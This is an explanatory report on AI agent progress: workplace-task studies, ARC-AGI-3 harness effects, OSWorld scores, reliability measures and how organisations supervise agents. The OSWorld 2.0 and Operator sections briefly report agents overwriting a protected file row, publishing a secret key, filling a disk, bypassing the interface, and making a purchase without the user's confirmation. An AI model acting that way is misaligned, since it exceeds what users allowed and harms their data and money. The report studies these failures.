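The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users. If an agent gets 49 of the 50 steps in an expense claim right but sends the wrong amount at the last step, the accounts department gains little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. A measure found that late can explain why the jump happened, but could not have been used to forecast it.

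### Workplace text and the rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large study of workplace tasks, found much more gradual progress than METR's results suggest. The paper describes progress as a "crashing wave" if success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so that a small improvement turns failure into success for a narrow band of tasks. Progress is a "rising tide" if success depends only weakly on length, so that an improvement helps a little on almost every task.

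The MIT FutureTech researchers started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples that contained all the necessary information. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 then wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

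The raters considered 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. They judged about half to be at least as good as an average worker's and 27% to be better. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by only 0.27. This would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When the researchers fitted METR's data, the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to about 34%.

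Newer models were better by about the same amount at every task length. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. At that rate the share of failures halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, most of the tasks will have success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, or about 0.9 to 1.5 nines. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

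The same progress looks extremely fast when measured as a time horizon, which doubles every 2.7 months. Because the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success moves the 50% point a long way. With METR's steeper slope, the same gain in log-odds would have doubled the horizon only about every 11 months. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

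They also tried to explain why their slope differs from METR's. Excluding METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, which became −0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates could have flattened the curve for the workplace tasks, but the typical error would need to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the difference in the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while the workplace tasks leave more room for judgement and cover many more fields.

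However, the workplace results may not apply to agents, because each model received everything it needed and wrote one answer. It did not have to open files, operate software or deal with the results of its earlier actions. In the study's mathematical account, the slope becomes steeper when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, should therefore have a steeper slope, closer to the crashing wave.

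A gradually rising average can also conceal sudden changes in individual tasks. If models master one type of report in March, another in June and a third in September, average success rises gradually, but people who write only one of those types see a sudden improvement. The study rated at most two examples of each task, too few to show when performance on individual tasks changed. Mertens also warns, in Seb Murray's article *How will AI automation hit*, against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that employers can automate today.

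### When delegation starts to pay

Employers automate a task when it pays to do so, which can turn gradual improvement into a sudden change in use. Suppose a person can check an agent's result at cost h and catches every error. An undetected failure costs C. Without checks, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, where p is the agent's success rate. Leaving the agent unchecked is cheaper when this loss is less than h, so the success rate must exceed

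1 − h/C.

If checking an expense claim costs $2 and a failure costs $50, skipping the check saves money only when the agent is more than 96% reliable. If a failure costs $2,000, the threshold is 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in the cost of a failure adds one nine to the required reliability.

An agent can be worth using much earlier if someone checks its work. Suppose doing a claim by hand costs w, running the agent costs r, checking its result costs h, and a clerk redoes by hand every claim that fails the check. The agent saves money when its success rate, p, is greater than (r + h)/w. If it costs $1 to run the agent, $2 to check the result and $20 to do the claim by hand, the agent saves money when it succeeds more than 15% of the time.

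Adoption jumps if these thresholds are similar and rises gradually if they vary. If every department pays $2 for a check and $50 for a failure, none should leave the agent unchecked at 95% success and all should at 97%. Suppose instead that failure costs range from $20 to $20,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The thresholds then range from 90% to 99.99%, and each nine the agent gains, such as going from 90% to 99%, lets another third of the work go unchecked.

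Real adoption is usually slower and less tidy because users do not know p and have to estimate it from trials. A department may need thousands of claims to establish that an agent is 99.9% reliable. News that a tool has become good enough can speed up adoption by prompting many people to try it at once.

### The change in coding agents in December 2025

Many programmers said that coding agents became useful for serious work quite suddenly around December 2025. One was Karpathy, who had been listing the agents' shortcomings in October. A shared threshold could explain this, because programmers everywhere get access to a new model on the same day and many of them test and review code in similar ways.

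METR's measurements do not show a step at that time. Between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, the 50% horizon rose by almost exactly what METR's long-run trend predicts for those three and a half months. Both estimates are uncertain enough to hide a jump, but they are at least consistent with smooth improvement that passed a threshold.

Anthropic's usage data are less consistent with a single threshold shared by all programmers. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly through that period, and experienced users delegated more readily than new ones. Each programmer may have changed habits abruptly while total use rose gradually.

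METR's review of Anthropic suggests that capability may also have started to improve faster at about the same time. The best explanation is probably that improvement really did accelerate and took many programmers past their thresholds within a few months. A proper test would track how often programmers delegated particular kinds of task as the agents' success rates on those tasks rose.

### Candidates for real steps

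Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been fast enough to look like a step, even though no adoption threshold was involved. This test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% by September with the foundation's Standard harness. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling this a "meaningful step change".

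Claude Opus 5's intermediate score of 30.16% in late July makes the rise look more continuous. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September, so Astra roughly continued the earlier pace. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and even a steady climb at this pace is far faster than that of the models in the MIT study, which gained only about 0.36 in a year.

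Changing the harness produced a much clearer step. With ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with no change to the model. Its shortfall from a perfect score fell from 37.3 percentage points to 0.1, a gain of about 2.6 nines. The run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This helps in a game whose rules the player has to discover, because the model can build on what it has already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting off, 34 points higher than with the Standard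 harness and maximum reasoning.

Other models show the same effect as Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes turning on similar memory features for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With these on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source harness. This is a vendor's own result, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

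People can easily mistake a change of harness for progress in models. As TNW points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high. A benchmark gain from a change of harness can also exaggerate the improvement that users notice. Users whose product already preserves an agent's reasoning have had much of the benefit all along, while an update can give other users a large improvement overnight.

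Studies of emergence may underestimate such jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that academic studies often change a model's size while keeping the surrounding software fixed. Improvement in combined benchmark scores then tends to look continuous, but better software and further training might produce larger jumps.

### How often technology has jumped

Historical cases offer a rough guide to how surprising a real step would be. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, searched for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more progress on some measure than the previous trend would have brought in a century. Another five each brought between ten and 100 years' worth of progress. The group's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, lists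 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

Large jumps have therefore happened, but ten events in 37 trends is not a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked mainly at cases that someone had already suggested might be discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by starting from a separate list of 50 technologies. It finds 12 with apparently big jumps and assumes that closer study would confirm a third of them, which leaves four in 50, or 8%. The essay suggests that even this may be too high.

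Neither figure is the probability of a step in a particular year. The survey's measure also suits slow trends better than fast ones. If METR's time horizon doubles three times a year, a century of progress is 300 doublings, and no new model could plausibly add that much. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was only about two and a half months ahead of a trend of doubling every four months.

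## How has progress in computer use gone since 2024?

The best score on OSWorld, a popular test of computer-use agents, was about 12% in April 2024. By August 2026 a single model had reached 86%, above the 72% that people scored. Better models account for much of this rise, but developers also gave their agents more steps and better harnesses, and the test's makers fixed problems in it.

### How a computer-use agent works

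A computer-use agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a screenshot and the user's instruction. The model returns an action, such as clicking at a point 300 pixels across and 540 down, typing text or pressing Ctrl+C. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit. In Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use (beta)*, the program acts on a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), which protects the user's own files from mistakes.

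Some harnesses also give the model an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen. Others use a large model to plan each step and a smaller one to find the exact point to click.

An agent can make mistakes at every stage. When filing the expense claim, it might misread a total, click just beside the upload button or not know which menu to open. It might forget a rule it read 100 screens earlier, or report that the claim was submitted without checking. Because it works from screenshots, the screen can also change before it acts. On a hotel-booking page in *OSWorld 2.0*, a moving pop-up had shifted by the time agents tried to click its close button.

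### What OSWorld tests

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, using programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one program. When the agent stops, a script scores it only on the final state of the machine, for example by checking whether a spreadsheet contains the right values or whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the browser.

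Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by saying so, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8%. The best of the first results was only slightly better. GPT-4, working from accessibility trees, scored 12.2%, and no model working from screenshots alone scored above 5.8%. The models repeated actions, had trouble finding the right point to click and could not cope with unexpected windows. Computer science students who had never used the software scored 72.4% and took a median of 112 seconds per task.

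### From 12% to 86%

The table lists leading scores since then. The October 2024 scores are from Anthropic. Those for early 2025 are from the public leaderboard, as recorded in *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025). The scores after the repair are from the official board, as copied in *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) by Yutori, an agent developer.

| Date | System | Score | Step limit | Harness |
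|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 15 | accessibility tree, no screenshots |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 15 | model alone |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 50 | model alone, improved prompt |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 100 | model alone |
| March 2025 | Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.5% | 50 | several models |
| By May 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 100 | model alone |
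| **July 2025** | **XLANG Lab repairs the test** | | | |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 50 | model alone |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 | several models, can run code |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 | model alone |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | can run code, ten attempts per task |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 100 | model alone |
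| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | can run code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | model alone |

XLANG Lab, the research group behind the test, explains the repair in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems. Some tasks had become harder or impossible because websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Some scoring scripts also rejected correct work. For instance, when a task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, it should not have mattered whether the agent also changed the blank line between them. The group mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks.

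Four systems were scored with the same step limit before and after the repair, so their gains give a rough estimate of its effect. Two versions of UI-TARS gained 0.5 and 1.2 points, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 gained 4.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6. XLANG Lab had also written its own harness for the Claude models, which may explain part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain. Even the largest gain is small compared with the rise from 12% to 86%.

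### Models, harnesses and step limits

In October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose by half without any change to the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the company improved the prompt and raised the step limit from 15 to 50. The official leaderboard has since added tests of three later Claude models at several step limits.

| Step limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
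|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.1% | 31.2% | 42.9% |
| 50 | 35.8% | 43.9% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 35.6% | 41.4% | 62.9% |

The step limit affects how smooth this progress looks. With a limit of 50 steps, progress was steady, at 0.12 log-odds a month from February to May and 0.13 from May to September. With 100 steps, the pace rose from 0.09 to 0.20, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like a jump. One reason is that raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps added nearly five points to its score and nothing to the older models' scores. Another is noise, since each score comes from a single run. An error of two points in Claude 4 Sonnet's 100-step score would account for about 40% of the apparent change in pace.

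Harnesses produced some of the largest jumps. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% in the Agent S2.5 harness, both with 100 steps. XLANG Lab notes that such harnesses can greatly improve reasoning models not trained for computer use. Scores also rose between model releases. The best harness for Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.1% in December 2025 with a single attempt per task, and another reached 76.3% with the same model in April 2026. Unlike the earlier harness, the later one could run code.

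When agents overtook people depends on what counts as an agent. Agent S3 passed the human score of 72.4% by 0.2 points in December 2025, but it attempted each task ten times and submitted one result. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. On the official leaderboard, models working alone first passed the human score in April 2026. OpenAI reports 75.0% for GPT-5.4, according to LLM Stats, but the leaderboard has no result for that model.

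With the harness and step limit held constant, models improved fast but fairly gradually. Scores rose from 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, an average gain of about 0.14 log-odds a month. That is nearly five times the pace in MIT's study of workplace text and about an eighth of the pace on ARC-AGI-3. A score of 86% is still below one nine of reliability (90%).

### What a high score shows

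Epoch AI inspected every task and concluded that a near-perfect score would show that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs. Half of the tasks need six or fewer actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 5% need more than 50. A typical task is to fill the background of an image with green.

The score also reflects skills other than using a graphical interface. About 15% of tasks need only typed commands in a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with a short program. An agent that gets better at writing code can therefore improve its score without getting better at using a mouse. Guessing what an instruction means is often the hardest part. For example, the two reviewers could not agree whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it.

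About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the instruction was to zoom out a little, but the script accepted any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Another 10% or so depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab changed about 10% of the instructions again after the July repair. Comparisons over time are therefore not accurate to the number of decimal places reported.

The 72% human score is an imperfect baseline because it comes from the original 2024 test, in which students lost some points to faulty tasks or scripts that have since improved. People might score higher on the repaired version, and they would probably also do better with programs they use every day.

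### Speed and wasted steps

An agent can pass a test and still be too slow to use. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as the main model. The agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the time, while clicking and typing took about 2%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model the full history of previous steps at every step.

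The researchers also worked out by hand a short way of doing each task and compared it with the records of 16 agents. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. To combine success with efficiency, the study multiplies each success by

steps needed / steps taken.

An agent that takes 12 steps to complete a six-step task earns half a point. This measure lowers the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 from 41.4% to 28.2%. The score drops to 17.4% under a stricter standard that counts actions needing no new screenshot, such as clicking a field and typing in it, as one step.

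Newer agents often send several actions at once. With this feature, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 191 without it. On a subset of the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra about 40, according to OpenAI figures listed in Steel.dev's tracker of agent scores. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes per task on the full test. Agents may now be faster than people at long computer tasks, although OpenAI simulated the delays and agents still leave most of these tasks incomplete.

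### The longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its partners released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the old tasks had become too easy. Each of the 108 new tasks is a complete piece of work, such as an expense claim. Instead of using live websites, the team built copies of 31 services, including email, a bank and a team chat. Messages can arrive during a task and change what the agent should do, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

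A script checks an average of about 27 points per task. An agent gets full credit only if it passes every check, and partial credit is the weighted share it passes. Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions, the best system in the original study, completed 20.6% of tasks in full and averaged 54.8% partial credit, compared with 13.0% and 49.5% for GPT-5.5. On the tasks they did not finish, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43% and GPT-5.5 averaged 42%, so the gap in partial credit came mainly from Claude Opus 4.8 finishing more tasks. It cost about $72 per attempt, compared with $25 for GPT-5.5.

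GPT-5.5's results stayed flat when researchers gave the same model more steps, which is different from a plateau over time. The full-credit scores at 150 steps come from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, and the partial-credit scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Full credit, 150 steps | Full credit, 500 steps | Partial credit, 150 steps | Partial credit, 300 steps | Partial credit, 500 steps |
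|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (batched actions) | 13.0% | 13.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (single actions) | 4.6% | 13.9% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (single actions) | 4.6% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 averaged only 95 steps per task when it was allowed 500. It usually ended its attempts well before the limit, so a higher limit would not have helped in those cases. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, so a limit of 150 cut off many of its attempts. In a test at 150 steps, GPT-5.5 would have seemed nearly three times as good at finishing tasks, but at 500 steps Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead by one task.

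### Why agents fail on long tasks

Agents fully complete far fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those that take over 163 minutes. Their partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high, so they usually got much of the work right. Small errors compound over a long task, and any error rules out full credit.

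*OSWorld 2.0* finds that agents failed because they lost track of information, and rarely because they could not click or write code. In a purchase-order task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed an approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

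In other failures, the work looked right but was wrong. Agents given an engineering drawing built a plausible model of a bracket with the wrong geometry. In the expense claim, an agent checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but some fields and documents were wrong. These diagnoses come from reading records of mostly single runs, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

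The time a task takes a person was also a weaker guide to its difficulty for agents than in METR's software tasks. Of the tasks that people could do in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Agents working from occasional screenshots often cannot close a moving pop-up or notice a badly edited picture, which people do easily. Longer time horizons in software therefore do not guarantee equal progress in computer use.

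Checking only that the final state is correct can also miss damage. One agent published a code project but included a secret access key. Another downloaded audio files until the disk was full. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, which might be harmless in a test but could break an employer's rules.

### Newer models and used-up tests

By late November 2026, newer models had raised both kinds of score on OSWorld 2.0. The table uses Steel.dev's list.

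| System | Who ran the test | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | the test's makers | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the test's makers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

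The testing conditions differ, and an August release of the test changed some tasks and grading. However, partial scores from different testers agree fairly well for several models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% and 55.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 62.6% to 65.7%, and Claude Opus 5 scored from 68.3% to 70.6%. The gain of at least 12 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 is much larger than the differences between testers, so most of it probably came from the model. The 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because nobody else has reported a full-credit score for it on the unmodified test.

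Harness developers also lowered the cost. Simular, which helped to create the test, reports that its Sai agent completed 28.3% of tasks in full at $15.70 per attempt. That is about $56 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 score almost the same on the older test, at 83.5% and 83.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, however, Opus 5 fully completes 31.4% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for Opus 4.8. The flat scores on the older test are therefore better evidence that the test is saturated than that the models have stopped improving.

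Scores on the older test can still rise a little, since Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and one harness reached 90.2%. But Epoch AI found that 10% of the tasks were faulty, and if a similar share still is, those faults could account for many of the remaining failures. Where the official leaderboard repeated runs of the same system, scores typically varied by up to about two points, so the test can no longer reliably rank the best models.

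The best score on that leaderboard for a model working alone had also barely moved earlier, from 62.9% in October 2025 to 63.3% in January 2026, but for a simpler reason. Claude Opus 4.5 came out during that period, and the leaderboard lists results for it only inside other companies' harnesses, where it scored 64% or more with a single attempt per task.

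## How far does reliability in real work lag behind test scores?

An OSWorld score is an average over prepared tasks, and most published scores come from a single run. An employer who wants to hand expense claims to an agent also needs to know whether it will repeat its results next week, cope with a differently worded request and warn someone when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed twelve measures to answer such questions.

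### Twelve measures of reliability

The researchers took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers in those fields ask whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), keeps working when conditions change (robustness), fails in ways people can foresee (predictability) and does limited damage when it fails (safety).

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA test, which involve web searches and work with files. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. The table's last column describes the results over about 24 months of model releases.

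| Group | Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether five runs of a task end the same way | low for all models, little improvement |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | whether runs use the same kinds of action | fairly high |
| Consistency | Order of actions | whether runs take actions in the same order | much lower than for the mix |
| Consistency | Resources | whether runs cost about the same in money, time and tool calls | highly variable, especially on GAIA |
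| Robustness | Faults | accuracy when tools time out or return errors | near the maximum |
| Robustness | Environment | accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names | near the maximum |
| Robustness | Wording | accuracy when instructions are reworded | varies widely, modest gains in the latest models |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether 80% confidence means 80% success | clear improvement |
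| Predictability | Discrimination | whether successes get higher confidence than failures | better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Predictability | Brier score | the squared gap between confidence and result | better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | clear improvement |
| Safety | Harm | how serious the violations are | mostly low or moderate |

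For outcome consistency, each task gets a score of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results never vary. This is deliberate, since the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

However, an agent can improve greatly without raising this score. If its success rate on a task climbs from 10% to 90%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0 at a 50% success rate, then returns to 0.64. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because by luck it mostly succeeds at some tasks and mostly fails at others. A later version of the paper corrects a mistake in this calculation, so figures quoted from the early version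 may differ.

### What improved

Calibration and safety improved most. Early models were often highly confident on tasks they then failed. Recent ones, particularly Claude models, estimate their success rates on GAIA much more accurately, but all models were still overconfident on the customer-service tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules on those tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

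A well-calibrated agent may still not show a user which results to check. Suppose an expense agent gets 70% of claims right and reports 70% confidence on every claim. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an accounts department decide which claims to give to a clerk. Deciding that requires discrimination, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have been noticeably more accurate with their low-confidence tasks set aside.

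Agents also coped well with broken tools but remained sensitive to how tasks were worded. Rewording tasks lowered performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. A τ-bench customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas a GAIA agent may start a different web search.

### Could the overall score hide gains?

The overall reliability score is the equally weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This is a good reason, but the score then omits one of the two areas that improved most. Calibration counts only through the Brier score, and two of the three robustness measures were already too high to rise much. An agent also loses points for changing the order of its actions,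 even when both orders work equally well, and the researchers accept that some users should ignore this measure.

The overall reliability score can rise only slightly even when an agent improves in ways that matter a great deal to users. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 90% to 100% on every task, and its stated confidence always equals its success rate. Outcome consistency rises by 0.36, but it makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it adds 0.04. The Brier score improves from 0.91 to 1, which adds another 0.03. The agent no longer fails, yet its overall reliability has risen by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

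Outcome consistency and GAIA discrimination are also weak when measured separately, so the evidence for a lag does not depend on the overall score alone. The researchers argue that even very capable models need their reliability measured, because capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, one agent may fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails at random.

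The finding may not hold for other harnesses, because the researchers used only one per test, and neither was a commercial product such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

### Computer-use agents on people's own tasks

Tests of real requests do not always give lower scores than benchmarks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set tasks for computer-use agents. Each person chose a Windows or Ubuntu computer in the cloud, opened any files or websites the task needed and typed a request. Two anonymous agents attempted it on identical machines, and the person watched recordings, marked each attempt as correct or not and chose the better one. The published results use 2,201 of these comparisons,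 covering 12 agents.

| Agent | OSWorld | Correct on users' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 49.9% |
| CoAct-1 | about 60% | 41.8% |

The first three agents did better with users than on OSWorld. Users' requests averaged only about 17 words, and a person may accept a result that a strict script would reject. These agents are 2025 models, so the percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of test than for judging current agents.

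CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, dropped by about 18 points. Its sample was small, but the drop is larger than the margin of error, which is about nine points either way. The agent did well on technical jobs such as debugging, but on general tasks it often used code where clicking would have worked better, and its failures did not always show on the screen. An agent's design can therefore suit a benchmark better than it suits ordinary users.

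Wang and colleagues describe errors similar to those seen in OSWorld 2.0. Agents lost track of information during repetitive work, such as converting many files. They guessed at missing details instead of asking, and they added text to a field when they should have replaced what was there. Users most often preferred agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the faster one.

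### What became of Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user, in January 2025. It replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July and closed the Operator site at the end of August. Users in the Arena study marked only 37.4% of Operator's attempts correct. In another incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A success rate may not reflect this kind of compliance failure.

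ChatGPT agent could also write code and produce documents, but it succeeded on only three of 240 projects (1.3%) in a test of paid freelance work (Hills, *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*).

Computer use has since become one tool among several. In the same test of freelance work, the evaluators now run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for taking screenshots and clicking. The agent can write a program when that is easier than using the screen.

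### How organisations run agents

Many organisations get dependable results by limiting what an agent does before a person steps in. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 86 systems in the survey that were in production or a pilot, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for 50 steps.

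These teams usually chose simple methods. In 70% of cases they used a model without further training, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. Reliability was still their biggest development problem. Newer models did not always help, because teams had often tuned their prompts and checks to the old model's behavior. One team kept older models running alongside new ones for this reason.

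Speed was less of a problem than the slow agents on OSWorld might suggest, because about two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Many of them worked in the background, for instance preparing insurance approval requests for clinicians. Several teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could check the work.

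The survey cannot show how often attempts to use agents fail, because it focuses on systems that had already reached users or a pilot. Many participants also came from the researchers' own professional networks. The survey ended before programmers reported the change in coding agents in December 2025, so the ten-step figure may be out of date, especially for software.

### How people supervise Claude

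In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they still watched the work and interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

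Claude classified the tool calls. Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model, so humans may have later checked some actions that looked unsupervised. Progress is clearer among Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, shows how much the definition of success matters. A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved their aim. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. The model also rated how well each person understood the task, regardless of whether they could program.

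| User's expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |

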